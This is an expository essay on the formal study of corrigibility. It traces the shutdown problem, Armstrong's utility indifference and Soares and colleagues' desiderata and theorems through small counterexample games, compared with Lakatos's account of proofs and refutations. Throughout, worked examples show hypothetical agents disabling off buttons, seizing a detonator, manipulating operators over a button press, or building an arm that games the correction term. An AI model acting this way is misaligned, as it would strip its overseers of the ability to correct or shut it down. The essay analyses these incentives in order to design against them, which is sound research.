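# How small counterexample games shaped the formal study of corrigibility

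## Corrigibility, small games and Lakatos on counterexamples

Corrigibility is the disposition of an artificial agent to tolerate or assist correction by the people who operate it, up to and including shutdown. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues introduced the notion in the workshop paper *Corrigibility* (2015), where they admitted that they had no design that achieved it, even for an off button, the crudest kind of correction. Researchers have mostly studied the problem through small decision problems with a few actions, a button and a handful of payoffs. One researcher proposes a design, another finds a small situation in which it misbehaves, and then people argue about what has to change.

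### Why a goal gives a reason to avoid shutdown

The agent in these problems is usually an expected utility maximiser. It has one function that assigns every possible outcome a number, called its utility. For each available action, the agent multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the results. Then it takes the action with the highest total.

Suppose a delivery robot's utility is the number of parcels it delivers today. The main road yields 6 parcels. A shortcut yields 10 if a bridge is open and 4 if it is closed, and the two are equally likely. The shortcut has an expected yield of (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 4) = 7 parcels, so the robot takes it.

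Now the robot has an off button. With probability 0.4, its operator will press the button at midday and the robot will finish with 3 parcels delivered. Otherwise it will finish with 10. If the robot leaves the button alone, it can expect to deliver (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 3) = 7.2 parcels on average. If it stops to disconnect the button, it loses one delivery but is certain to finish with 9. Since 9 is more than 7.2, it disconnects the button.

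The robot's utility function has no term for buttons, operators or survival. If p is the probability of a press, v_on the score if the robot keeps running and v_off the score if it stops, then disconnecting the button raises the robot's expected score whenever doing so loses it less than p × (v_on − v_off), which here is 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 parcels. The expression is also positive for an agent that counts theorems proved or patients cured, as long as it gets more of them by running than by stopping. Soares and colleagues, who credit the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, therefore conclude that almost any utility function gives an agent an incentive to prevent its own shutdown. The slogan version, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", appears in *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”* on the website If Anyone Builds It.

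The same calculation gives the robot a reason to resist a change of goal. If the operator wants to reprogram it to deliver letters, the robot expects that fewer parcels will be delivered. Telling the robot that its makers always intended it to deliver letters doesn't help, because it will judge that information by its effect on parcels.

"Almost any" describes the space of possible goals, and some readers doubt how much it implies about the machines people will really build. In the discussion under alignment researcher Paul Christiano's essay *My research methodology* (2021), one commenter drew on the work of Ben Garfinkel to make a comparison with bridges. Most physically possible bridge designs would fall down at once, yet it is safe to bet that a finished bridge will stay up. Another commenter replied that the comparison assumes someone can already sketch a bridge that stands. This disagreement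 is about the odds of disaster. Arithmetic like that in the parcel example can settle the narrower question of whether a designer has removed the incentive, as claimed.

### What corrigibility requires

The informal definition that Soares and colleagues gave has four parts. A corrigible agent

1. at least tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
2. does not try to manipulate or deceive them;
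3. tends to repair safety measures such as the shutdown button when they break, or at least reports the fault;
4. preserves the programmers' ability to correct or shut down the system, even as it creates new subsystems or modifies itself.

An agent can easily meet one of these requirements and fail another. A robot that obeys a working button but ignores a corroded wire satisfies the first and fails the third. The fourth concerns successor agents, which are any new agents or subsystems that an agent builds, or modified versions of itself. If the delivery robot builds a second robot without a button and hands over its afternoon round, pressing the first robot's button no longer stops those deliveries, even though the button still works.

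Soares and colleagues also wanted an agent that meets the definition because it has no incentive to avoid a press, rather than because penalties deter it. A 5-point penalty for disconnecting the button would lower that option's score from 9 to 4, well below 7.2. But the robot would still gain from any way of avoiding a press that the wording of the penalty misses. If it can park where the operator cannot reach the button by giving up half a parcel, that option scores 9.5. Soares and colleagues argued that such penalties set the agent searching for loopholes, and that code which runs this search is dangerous even if it finds none. They wrote that someone whose toaster design burns the bread should not add a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

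*Corrigibility* sets a demanding standard, that a machine should have no incentive to resist correction even if it is unable to resist. This matters because a smarter-than-human agent may find its way around limits that looked solid to its makers. The standard also let researchers study machines that nobody had built, since an incentive in this sense is a difference between two expected utilities, which anyone can work out on paper.

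The formal part of "Corrigibility" narrows the topic to the shutdown problem, which is to design a useful agent that shuts down when asked and tries neither to prevent nor to cause the request. The paper states this problem as five desiderata, properties that any proposed solution must have, and tests candidate designs against them.

### Counterexample games

A counterexample game is a decision problem with the fewest actions, events and payoffs needed to make a proposed design misbehave. The parcel robot with its button is an example. It has two actions and one uncertain event, and it refutes the claim that an agent with a harmless goal will let people switch it off. The model in Soares and colleagues is barely larger. The agent acts, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts once more. Soares and colleagues wanted "a small, formalized model" in which to begin understanding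 corrigibility more generally, and had no plan to attach literal buttons to real machines.

Small games make it easier to identify why a robot resists being switched off. If a robot disabled its off switch in a detailed warehouse simulation, the designer could plausibly blame a software bug, a faulty sensor, some quirk of the robot's training or a bad estimate of how often people press the switch. In the parcel game, the robot's beliefs are accurate and its reasoning takes one line, so the fault lies in what the designer told it to maximise. The game also gives the exact point at which the behaviour would change. If disconnecting the button lost the robot more than 2.8 parcels, it would leave the button alone.

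In an essay about alignment research generally, Christiano describes his own research as alternating between inventing a plausible algorithm and inventing a plausible story of how it fails. He gives two more reasons for working with simple cases. First, thinking of one story in which an algorithm fails is often easier than characterising how it behaves in practice, so the researcher can move between the two steps faster. Second, an algorithm that is supposed to work in the worst case has to work in simple, extreme cases too. He concedes that a story about the world never becomes fully precise, as a graph in computer science does, because too much is going on in the world. Counterexample games are that precise, but only because they leave out nearly all of the world.

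A counterexample game shows that a design fails in at least one situation within the designer's stated assumptions. Readers can easily mistake this for a forecast. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, an essay on a method in which one role proposes and the other tries to break the proposal, describes this confusion in the case of wireheading, where an agent seizes control of its own reward signal. Readers of the alignment literature could come away thinking that researchers confidently expect agents trained on rewards to do this, when the point is only that reward signals alone cannot rule it out. A single counterexample is enough to refute a guarantee that the design works, but it does little to undermine a claim that the design usually works until somebody shows that similar situations are common.

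Many of the proposals come as guarantees. A forum comment by an author of several corrigibility papers, *OK, Below I will provide links to few mathematically precise papers*, describes the usual procedure. The researcher states corrigibility, or some component of it, as a mathematical property and constructs an agent in enough detail to show that the property holds, perhaps only for part of the agent's lifetime or under boundary assumptions. The philosopher Thornley likewise expects a solution to consist of conditions on an agent's preferences, a proof that those conditions make the agent shut down when it should, and a training regimen to instil those preferences. The subject therefore has conjectures, proofs and small counterexamples, and the philosophy of mathematics has a famous account of how these interact.

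### Lakatos and Euler's formula

Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) was a Hungarian-born philosopher who taught at the London School of Economics. *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (Lakatos, 1963) was the first of four articles, later a book, written as an argument in an imaginary classroom. The class is discussing polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. Leonhard Euler conjectured that V − E + F = 2 for any polyhedron with V vertices (corners), E edges and F faces. A cube, for example, has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

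In a proof that goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy, the teacher imagines the surface as thin rubber, cuts out one face, and stretches the rest flat. For the cube, vertices minus edges plus faces is now 8 − 12 + 5 = 1, and the teacher has to show that this total is always 1 for the flat network. The next step is to draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total does not change. The cube's network needs five diagonals, which give 8 − 17 + 10 = 1. The teacher then removes the triangles one at a time. Each removal takes away either an edge and a face, or two edges, a vertex and a face, and neither changes the total. The last triangle has a total of 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

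Each step rests on a lemma, a smaller claim that the proof needs, and the pupils attack the lemmas before the formula. One of them removes a triangle from the middle of the network. This takes away a face but no edge or vertex, so the total changes and the last step of the proof fails. Lakatos called an example that refutes a lemma a local counterexample, and one that refutes the main conjecture a global counterexample. The triangle is only a local counterexample, because the cube still satisfies Euler's formula. The teacher repairs the proof by specifying that the triangles removed must be on the boundary, but the pupil finds an order of removal that defeats this version too.

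The next counterexample is the hollow cube, a cube with a smaller cube-shaped cavity inside it. It has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 12 faces, and 16 − 24 + 12 = 4, so it is a global counterexample. It is also a local one, because removing a face from either cube does not allow the remaining surface to be stretched flat.

One pupil wants to scrap the conjecture. Another, Delta, objects that the hollow cube is not a polyhedron. He now defines a polyhedron as a surface, which makes the hollow cube two polyhedra, one inside the other. Lakatos called this move monster-barring, which means rejecting a counterexample by redefining terms to exclude it. *Justifying Definitions in Mathematics* (2013) points out that the monster-barrer reinterprets the terms without consulting any proof of the conjecture. Delta soon needs another definition, because two tetrahedra joined along an edge form a single surface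 for which V − E + F = 6 − 11 + 8 = 3. A classmate jokingly suggests that he define a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2. Lakatos took these moves from history. His footnotes quote the mathematician Ernest de Jonquières making Delta's objection to the hollow cube in 1890, and report that an 1860 textbook came close to the classmate's definition.

Beta, a more conciliatory pupil, accepts the hollow cube as a genuine exception and narrows the claim to exclude it. He first says the formula holds for all polyhedra without cavities or tunnels, then adds another exclusion when the teacher reminds him of the joined tetrahedra. Eventually he limits the claim to convex polyhedra, those without dents or holes, where he expects no exceptions. This method, exception-barring, keeps a claim by restricting it to a domain thought to be safe. The teacher objects that Beta cannot know that this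 domain contains no further exceptions, and that he may have excluded many polyhedra for which the formula holds.

The teacher prefers to ask which step of the proof a counterexample breaks. He considers a picture frame with mitred corners, for which 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. With one face removed, the frame cannot be stretched flat, so he restricts the conjecture to "simple" polyhedra, those that can be stretched flat once a face is removed. The hollow cube also fails this condition, so it is no longer a counterexample. This method is lemma-incorporation, finding the hidden assumption that a counterexample violates and stating it as a condition of the claim. A pupil then sets a small cube on top of a large one. The result is simple in the teacher's sense, but 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. The triangulating step fails because one diagonal does not cut the ring-shaped face around the small cube's base in two.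 The teacher makes that step's assumption a condition too. Unlike convexity, which Cauchy's argument never used, both conditions come from steps in the proof, so a reader can see why the theorem needs them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) notes that conditions of this sort reduce the content of the original conjecture, and gives the example of a cube with a square hole drilled through it. The teacher's improved theorem doesn't cover this shape, even though its vertices, edges and faces satisfy Euler's formula (16 − 24 + 10 = 2).

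The most troublesome case in the dialogue is the cylinder, which has three faces, two circular edges and no vertices, so that 0 − 2 + 3 = 1. It is a global counterexample but not a local one, because it refutes the conjecture while satisfying every lemma the class has written down. The lemma "Every diagonal cuts the face in two" is vacuously true of a circle, which has no diagonals. Such a counterexample shows that the proof relied on an unstated lemma, in this case that diagonals can divide every face into triangles, and the remedy is to find that lemma and state it. A counterexample that is only local calls for a better proof, and one that is both local and global calls for a new condition on the conjecture.

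### Where the comparison strains

Corrigibility researchers do not appear to have described their work in Lakatos's terms. Applying his labels to their arguments is an outside interpretation, and they might well dispute some of the labels.

The parcel robot is a counterexample to the claim that an agent with a harmless goal has no reason to interfere with its off button. A monster-barrer could reply that a goal which leads to tampering was never truly harmless. That preserves the claim but doesn't help anyone build a robot. An exception-barrer could limit the claim to robots that cannot reach their buttons. Soares and colleagues would agree that simple, weak agents are easy to switch off, but this restriction excludes every agent that anyone was worried about. Lemma-incorporation starts with why the claim looked plausible. Counting parcels seemed to give the robot no stake in the button,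 which assumes that it expects to score as well switched off as running. In the game, it expects 3 if switched off and 10 if left running. Making the assumption an explicit condition repairs the claim. An agent that expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses its button has no reason to give up utility to interfere, because p × (v_on − v_off) is zero. Designers can also try to build agents that meet this condition, which is the idea behind utility indifference, the first proposal that the field studied in detail.

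The analogy has a serious limit, though. A mathematician defends a claim about objects that already exist. Mathematicians do revise definitions, but the revised concept may turn out to fit something real. The class first used "Eulerian" for whatever satisfied the formula, and *lakatos as dialectical realist* (2009) observes that the word did pick out something worth distinguishing, the polyhedra that can be continuously deformed into a sphere. The designer of an agent has no such fixed object to describe. When a game shows that a design violates a requirement, the designer may change the design, decide that the requirement was a mistake, or stop modelling agents as expected utility maximisers, and the game alone doesn't determine which to do. Pierre Duhem described a version of this difficulty in science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his thesis, a failed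 prediction refutes a theory and its auxiliary assumptions together, and logic doesn't determine which of them to give up.

Soares and colleagues ended their paper in this position. They thought there might be no simple way of combining two utility functions that met their desiderata. They also found that two of the desiderata were in tension, and wondered how to state them properly. They acknowledged that a solution might mean abandoning utility maximisation, but they didn't know what could replace it.

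This makes a change of definition harder to judge than it is in Lakatos's classroom. Delta's redefinitions lose only some interesting mathematics, but an engineer who redefines "manipulation" after a bad result may end up with an agent that satisfies the specification and still manipulates people. Yet the original requirement may have been wrong, in which case revising it is progress. Lakatos's preference for conditions that come out of the proof helps a little. A new requirement deserves more trust if it identifies the assumption that the game violated than if all it does is exclude the embarrassing case. Christiano finds some encouragement in the history of cryptography, where researchers began with loose stories about how an eavesdropper might learn something about a secret and gradually arrived at exact definitions of security. Research on corrigibility was still at the stage of loose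 stories in 2015, when "Corrigibility" said that it was not yet clear what corrigible behaviour entailed.

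## The shutdown game and utility indifference, 2010–2015

Stuart Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010), a technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University, begins with an AI whose motives nobody fully understands. A person sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up the AI at the first hint that it is turning against people. Like the parcel robot with its off button, the AI has an obvious countermove, which is to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong suggests altering the utility function so that the AI doesn't care whether the explosives go off.

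Suppose the AI assigns a utility of 100 to a successful takeover and 0 to a failed takeover or its own destruction. Seizing the detonator first complicates the plan, raising the chance of failure from 1% to 2%, so the expected utility is 98. If the AI ignores the detonator, the explosives will go off in 99% of the cases where the takeover would otherwise succeed, so the expected utility is only 0.99 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.99. The AI therefore seizes the detonator. If the utility function is changed so that an explosion also scores 100, ignoring the detonator has an expected utility of 99, while seizing it still has 98. The AI then chooses the simpler plan, and the explosion stops it about 98% of the time.

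Nobody can set those two scores equal by hand without knowing what a takeover is worth to the AI. Anyone who did know, Armstrong pointed out, would want to set that value to zero or minus infinity and be done with it. He wanted a method that works on a utility function too complicated for people to follow. His solution was to make the detonation depend on a random event X, such as a quantum measurement, which almost always comes out as 1 and then sets off the explosives. Worlds in which X comes out as 0 keep their original utility u. Worlds in which it comes out as 1 get a corrected utility v:

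v = u − U(E1) + U(E0)

Here E is a set of possible worlds that share the same history up to the measurement. U(E1) is the expected utility of the worlds in E where X is 1, and U(E0) is the expected utility of those where X is 0. Subtracting one and adding the other gives both groups of worlds the same expected utility for any u. Armstrong proved that an agent maximising v makes the same decisions before the measurement regardless of the probability that X is 1.

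The correction has to be calculated separately for each history. In the comments on his blog post *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, Armstrong gave an example of how a single correction fails. An AI doesn't know whether it has a backup copy, and thinks the two possibilities equally likely. If the explosives don't go off, it scores 2 either way. If they do, it scores 2 with a backup and 0 without one, which averages 1. A single correction therefore adds 1 to both explosion outcomes, making them 3 and 1, and the AI is indifferent. Then it learns that it has no backup. An explosion is now worth 1 to it and no explosion is worth 2, so it prefers that the explosives not go off. Separate corrections would add 2 in the history without a backup and nothing in the history with one, so the AI would remain indifferent after learning which history it was in.

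Armstrong preferred a quantum measurement to, say, a coin toss because its probability stays constant and the AI can never work out the result in advance. If it could, it would have to average over worlds it knew to be impossible, which means dividing zero by zero. He was less sure about an AI that rewrites itself. It seemed evident to him that such an AI would normally replace one indifferent utility function with another, but he warned that this was not automatic. For example, the AI might raise the value of defecting in worlds where the measurement never takes place.

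One reader of the blog post was unsure at first what the modified AI would do, then realised that it would act as if it were certain that the measurement would come out as 0. Armstrong agreed. The reader doubted that this would help much, because an AI that ignored the explosives would still have to guard against people cutting the power or pressing some other button, so it would appear cooperative until it could survive those too. Armstrong conceded that indifference might not help much in this case, though it might gain some time while the AI dealt with the other countermeasures.

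### From a detonator to a button

According to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, Armstrong's report was the first proposal for solving the shutdown problem and the first technical proposal for any part of corrigibility.

The term "corrigibility" came later, from a suggestion by Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. In May 2014 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, asked on Facebook for help naming the concept. Miles proposed "corrigible reasoning", using "corrigible" in its dictionary sense of capable of being corrected. Years later Yudkowsky remembered coining the term himself, until someone found the thread with Miles's suggestion.

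Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleagues Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares wrote "Corrigibility" with Armstrong. MIRI's announcement of 18 October, *New paper* (2014), presented it as opening up a new problem area, and Soares spoke about it at a conference in Austin, Texas, the following January. Armstrong's companion paper, *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), applied indifference to agents that learn their values from people. Such an agent has a motive to manipulate what it is taught, because it judges its future values by its current ones. Armstrong described an indifferent agent without this motive.

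Explosives work without the AI's cooperation, but replacing the detonator with a button meant that the agent had to carry out the shutdown itself, so it needed a second goal that would take over after a press. The AI also cannot affect the outcome of the quantum measurement, but it can influence whether programmers press a button, because they decide partly based on what it does and tells them.

The second goal is necessary because a programmer can't rely on a routine that halts the agent when the button is pressed. According to Arbital, an agent that is still searching for ways to make paperclips, and can edit its own code, will notice that the routine leads to fewer paperclips and remove it. The designer therefore has to put shutdown into the utility function, so that the agent wants to shut down after a press.

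### Three steps and five desiderata

The game in Soares and colleagues has three steps.

1. The agent chooses a first action, a1.
2. The programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which.
3. The agent chooses a second action, a2.

The agent knows how likely the programmers are to press the button after each possible first action, a1. It chooses a1 to maximise its expected utility, taking into account how it will respond to each observation. It then chooses a2 to maximise its utility, given what it has done and seen. The agent can therefore influence the programmers only through a1, which it takes before they decide.

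The programmers start with two utility functions. U_N, for normal work, is their first attempt to write down what they want, and they don't trust it. U_S rewards shutting down. Soares and colleagues assumed that someone could supply U_S, though they admitted this was unrealistic. For example, if the agent is halfway through constructing a building when someone presses the shutdown button, stopping the heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby, but dismantling the building could keep parts of the agent running for days.

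The problem is to combine U_N and U_S into a single function U. Soares and colleagues required five things of it:

1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent a press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or to cause a press in some other way.
4. U gives it an incentive to build subagents and successor agents only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
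5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

Without the fifth desideratum, an agent that always does nothing would pass. The third, which concerns an agent pressing its own off button, matters because an agent that has an incentive to have the button pressed but can't reach it has to get people to press it.

These five desiderata are narrower than the four-part informal definition in the same paper. They rule out incentives to cause or prevent a button press, but they don't rule out deception in general or require the agent to repair a worn button. An agent could therefore satisfy all five and still mislead its programmers about something unrelated to the button. Soares and colleagues offered the list as a set of minimum requirements for the shutdown problem.

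### Why a fixed shutdown reward fails

The obvious way to combine the two functions is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. If U_S gives a fixed reward c for shutting down after a press and a smaller one for continuing, the agent will shut down after a press whatever the exact amounts are, which satisfies the first desideratum.

If U_S were the agent's only utility function, the size of c wouldn't matter, because rewards of 1 and 0 lead to the same choices as rewards of 1,000 and 999. But when the agent also has U_N, it compares c with what it could get from normal work, and it can act on that comparison before the programmers reach the button.

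Suppose the agent has three possible first actions. The honest one is worth 10 by U_N if nobody presses the button, and leaves a 0.5 chance of a press. It could also mislead the programmers into thinking that all is well, which reduces the chance of a press to 0.1, or alarm them, which raises it to 0.9. Either manipulation takes some effort, so the agent gets only 9 from its normal work if no press follows. The expected utilities are:

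- honest: (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × c) = 5 + 0.5c
- preventing a press: (0.9 × 9) + (0.1 × c) = 8.1 + 0.1c
- causing a press: (0.1 × 9) + (0.9 × c) = 0.9 + 0.9c

| Shutdown reward c | Honest | Prevent | Cause | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | 8.6 | 5.4 | prevent |
| 9 | 9.5 | 9.0 | 9.0 | honest |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 | honest |
| 12 | 11.0 | 9.3 | 11.7 | cause |

Prevention beats honesty when c is below 7.75, because 8.1 + 0.1c is then greater than 5 + 0.5c. This is an instance of Theorem 1. If a first action lowers the chance of a press but also lowers U_N, it is still worthwhile when the shutdown reward is below some threshold. Under Theorem 2, actions that raise the chance of a press are worthwhile when the reward is above some threshold. Here, causing a press beats honesty when c is above 10.25.

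Both thresholds come from the same trade-off. If the agent switched from honest to manipulative work and the chance of a press stayed at 0.5, it would lose 1 unit of utility in the half of cases where it keeps running, an expected loss of 0.5. But manipulation also moves 0.4 of the probability from one outcome to the other. Preventing a press replaces a utility of c with 9, an expected gain of 0.4 × (9 − c), which exceeds 0.5 when c is below 7.75. Causing a press replaces 9 with c, an expected gain of 0.4 × (c − 9), which exceeds 0.5 when c is above 10.25.

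So any reward between 7.75 and 10.25 is safe in this example, but the width of the band depends on how much utility the agent loses by manipulating. If the manipulative actions are worth 9.9 instead of 9, the band runs from 9.775 to 10.025, and if they are worth 9.99, from 9.9775 to 10.0025. As the loss approaches zero, the band shrinks to the single value 10, which is what the honest action is worth if nobody presses the button. Soares and colleagues noted in a footnote that a roughly correct reward may be enough when the agent loses a lot of utility by manipulating. In Lakatos's terms, relying on this would be exception-barring, because it restricts the design to agents that find their programmers hard to fool, and a more capable agent would probably find it easier.

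The theorems don't depend on a definition of manipulation. Soares and colleagues described only a form that a manipulative action might take: it reduces the agent's utility under U_N and changes the chance of a press. They warned that this description is neither necessary nor sufficient. An agent that spends extra effort on making its subagents corrigible might reassure its programmers and so make a press less likely, but nobody would call that manipulation. Some real manipulation also doesn't have this form. This hardly matters for refuting a fixed reward, since one bad action that fits the description is enough, but it matters more for showing that a design is safe.

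Soares and colleagues were especially worried by a reward that is too high. Programmers install a shutdown button so that they can stop an agent that is doing something bad, so an agent that strongly wants the button pressed, and can't reach it, might do something bad on purpose. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) defends designing agents to want shutdown. Such an agent will press its own button if it has access to it, and if it escapes human control it will shut down rather than hurt anyone. The paper treats the risk that the agent will manipulate people into pressing the button as real but not so serious. This amounts to disputing the third desideratum rather than finding a utility function that meets it. The defence is most convincing when the agent can reach the button, but Soares and colleagues had in mind an agent that can't.

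The reasoning in Theorems 1 and 2 applies beyond shutdown. The blog post *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* recasts it as bets in a casino. A gambler with an even chance of winning $100 or $10 expects $55. If the casino offers to raise the chance of the larger prize to 75% while cutting that prize to $90, the gambler should accept, because the new bet is worth $70. But suppose a coin toss decides whether the gambler gets a red box or a blue box, each containing $100. Raising the chance of the red box to 75% while cutting the blue box's prize to $90 reduces the value of the bet from $100 to $97.50. When the prizes are equal, the gambler has no reason to pay to change the odds.

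### The correction term

In the worked example, setting c to exactly 10 makes the two prizes equal. Soares and colleagues' general rule for this simple version of the game is to set the shutdown reward to the highest utility the agent can get from U_N if nobody presses the button.

A fixed number still has to be right in advance and stay right. When programmers build an agent, they may not know what it will be able to achieve, and a later change in its prospects can give a previously indifferent agent a reason to manipulate its button. Soares and colleagues gave the example of an agent that wins the lottery. In the numbers used above, suppose a windfall raises the value of honest work from 10 to 20 and of manipulative work from 9 to 19, while c remains at 10. Honesty is now worth (0.5 × 20) + (0.5 × 10) = 15, and preventing a press is worth (0.9 × 19) + (0.1 × 10) = 18.1. If the values then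 drop to 4 and 3, honesty is worth 7 and causing a press is worth 9.3.

The remedy is to let the payment depend on what the agent has done. U is still equal to U_N if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, it is now U_S + f(a1), where f(a1) is a correction that depends only on the first action. To make the agent indifferent, its expected utility must be the same in both cases:

E[U_N | not pressed; a1] = E[U_S + f(a1) | pressed; a1]

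E stands for the expected value, the condition after the bar is whether a press occurs, and a1 is the first action taken. Since f(a1) is a fixed amount once the agent has taken a1, it can come out of the expectation on the right. Rearranging gives

f(a1) = E[U_N | not pressed; a1] − E[U_S | pressed; a1]

The first part is a bonus that compensates the agent for the normal work it misses if it has to stop, so it has no reason to prevent a button press. The second part subtracts what the agent expects to get from U_S, so it has no reason to cause one. Armstrong's 2010 correction has the same structure but sums over worlds that share a history instead of conditioning on a first action. Soares and colleagues noted that in a game with more steps, f would need a separate bonus and penalty for every partial history, as the example of the AI with the backup copy illustrates.

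Suppose U_S assigns 1 to shutting down after a press and 0 to continuing. After the honest action, f is 10 − 1 = 9, so a press followed by a shutdown is worth 1 + 9 = 10, the same as no press. After either manipulative action, f is 9 − 1 = 8, so the agent gets 9 with or without a press. Honesty is therefore worth more than either manipulation, and the press probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9 no longer affect the result. The lottery win no longer causes a problem either, because f rises by the same amount as U_N.

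The designer can calculate f, although its definition looks circular. f depends on what the agent expects to get after a press, which depends on its second action, a2. The agent chooses a2 by maximising U, which includes f. But the agent has already taken a1 by then, so f(a1) is the same for every available a2 and doesn't affect the choice. For example, after the honest action and a press, shutting down scores 1 + 9 = 10 and carrying on scores 0 + 9 = 9. Without the correction, the scores are 1 and 0, so shutting down still scores higher. The designer can therefore work out the second action from U_S alone if there is a press, and from U_N alone if there isn't, before calculating f.

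This is close to what Lakatos called lemma-incorporation. The parcel robot did not meet the condition that an agent expects as much utility if the button is pressed as if it is not, and the correction term builds that condition into the utility function.

### Theorems 3 to 5

Soares and colleagues proved three things about an agent that maximises the corrected U.

Theorem 3 is that after a press, the agent chooses its second action exactly as an agent maximising U_S would. This follows directly from the argument about circularity, and it satisfies the first desideratum as long as U_S rewards shutting down.

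By Theorem 4, the agent always prefers whichever first action has the higher E[U_N | not pressed; a1]. Call this value v. The correction makes the agent's expected utility v if the button is pressed, and it was already v if not. If p is the probability of a press, the overall expectation is p × v + (1 − p) × v = v, so the agent will not give up any U_N merely to change p. With a fixed reward of 9, the agent in the worked example would be honest if manipulation meant giving up 1 unit of U_N, but would manipulate to prevent a press if it meant giving up only 0.01. With the correction, it is honest in both cases.

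Theorem 4 does not give the agent a reason to avoid manipulation, though. If lying to the programmers and being honest are both worth 10 under U_N, the agent has no preference between them. If a lie makes the normal work go better, so that it is worth 10.1, the agent will lie, and any effect on the button is a side effect. The theorem rules out one motive for interfering with the button, but U_N still determines the rest of the agent's behavior, which is a problem because the programmers don't trust U_N.

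The proof also assumes that a press remains possible, but not certain, after every first action. If the agent could weld the button in place, a press would have probability zero, so E[U_S | pressed; a1] and f(a1) would be undefined. Armstrong had chosen a quantum measurement partly to avoid this problem. With an ordinary button, the designer has to define f(a1) separately for such actions.

By Theorem 5, this agent chooses its first action exactly as a U_N maximiser would if it believed that nobody would press the button. If nobody does press it, the agent keeps behaving like a U_N maximiser. Armstrong's reader had noticed this in 2010.

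The agent doesn't hold this false belief. It can estimate the chance of a press accurately, but the estimate doesn't affect its choice. The reader had suggested achieving the same effect by changing the AI's probabilities instead of its utilities, so that it would actually believe the measurement was certain to be 0. Armstrong thought this unwise because a sufficiently capable AI might work out that people had tampered with its beliefs, and why. Since it would still prefer one result to the other, it might then try to correct those beliefs. It would also have just seen something happen that it had considered impossible.

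Soares and colleagues took Theorem 5 to satisfy the fifth desideratum, that the agent otherwise maximise U_N, "for an appropriate interpretation" of maximising. Under that interpretation, an agent can maximise U_N by choosing a plan that will probably achieve nothing. Suppose a delivery robot has a 0.9 chance of a button press at noon, which would end its deliveries. One route delivers all 10 of its parcels in the afternoon, and another delivers 4 in the morning and 4 in the afternoon. The second route delivers more parcels on average, (0.9 × 4) + (0.1 × 8) = 4.4 against 0.1 × 10 = 1 for the first. But the corrected agent compares 10 with 8, as if it were certain to keep working through the afternoon, and takes the first route.

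### What the authors could claim

Soares and colleagues showed that a fixed shutdown reward is safe only if it is close to a value that changes with the agent's circumstances, and that the margin for error disappears as manipulation gets easier. They also gave a formula that finds the right reward automatically, and proved that the resulting agent obeys its shutdown button and won't sacrifice any normal work just to change the odds of a press.

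Soares and colleagues did not claim that utility indifference was enough to satisfy the second and third desiderata. By Theorem 4, the agent compares actions by their value if the button is not pressed, and it may be able to change that value by choosing when the button is pressed. They demonstrated this with a game involving a coin and a mechanical arm. The fourth desideratum fails outright, since by Theorem 6 the agent will sacrifice nothing to ensure that its successors can be switched off.

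The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* describes Armstrong's technique as a partial solution, but "not a fully satisfactory one". It lists as an open problem whether any utility function can make an agent switch preferences on demand without giving it an incentive to cause or prevent the switch.

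## The counterexamples to utility indifference, 2014–2015

Soares and colleagues published their corrected utility function together with two small games in which it fails, one involving a coin toss and the other a building site.

### The coin and the arm

An agent is about to watch a coin toss. Its utility function for normal work, U_N, assigns 10 to heads and 0 to tails. The agent can just watch, or it can first build a mechanical arm that will press the agent's shutdown button if the coin lands tails. Neither action affects the coin.

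By Theorem 4, the agent scores each first action by E[U_N | not pressed; a1], the expected value of its normal work given that nobody presses the button. If it only watches, heads and tails are still equally likely given no press, so the score is (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 0) = 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the probability of heads given no press is 1. The score is then (1 × 10) + (0 × 0) = 10, so the agent builds the arm.

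The extra 5 comes from the correction term. Suppose, as before, that U_S gives the agent 1 for shutting down after a press. With the arm in place, the correction is 10 − 1 = 9. If the coin lands heads, the agent gets 10 from its normal work. If it lands tails, the arm presses the button, the agent shuts down, and it gets 1 + 9 = 10, instead of the 0 it would have got without the arm. Soares and colleagues designed the correction to compensate the agent for work that a press interrupts, but a press after tails interrupts nothing of value. The agent still gets the full correction because it is based on the average over cases without a press, and the agent has used the arm to choose those cases.

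The agent would even give up normal work to build the arm. If building it used up 4 units of utility however the coin landed, the agent would still prefer the arm, 6 to 5, although the real average would fall from 5 to 1. This doesn't contradict Theorem 4, which guarantees only that the agent won't sacrifice utility *in the no-press cases* to change the odds of a press, and by that measure the arm is a gain even after losing the 4 units.

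The good outcome can be arbitrarily unlikely. For example, a lottery ticket that wins 99 with probability 0.01 and otherwise loses 1 has an expected value of zero. But if an arm presses the button whenever the ticket loses, buying the ticket scores 99.

The agent can also have the reverse incentive. Suppose an arm already exists that presses the button on heads. If the agent leaves the arm alone, the button stays unpressed only on tails, which scores 0. Removing the arm scores 5, so the agent removes it. Building the first arm violates the third desideratum, which forbids an incentive to cause a press. Removing the existing one violates the ban on an incentive to prevent a press.

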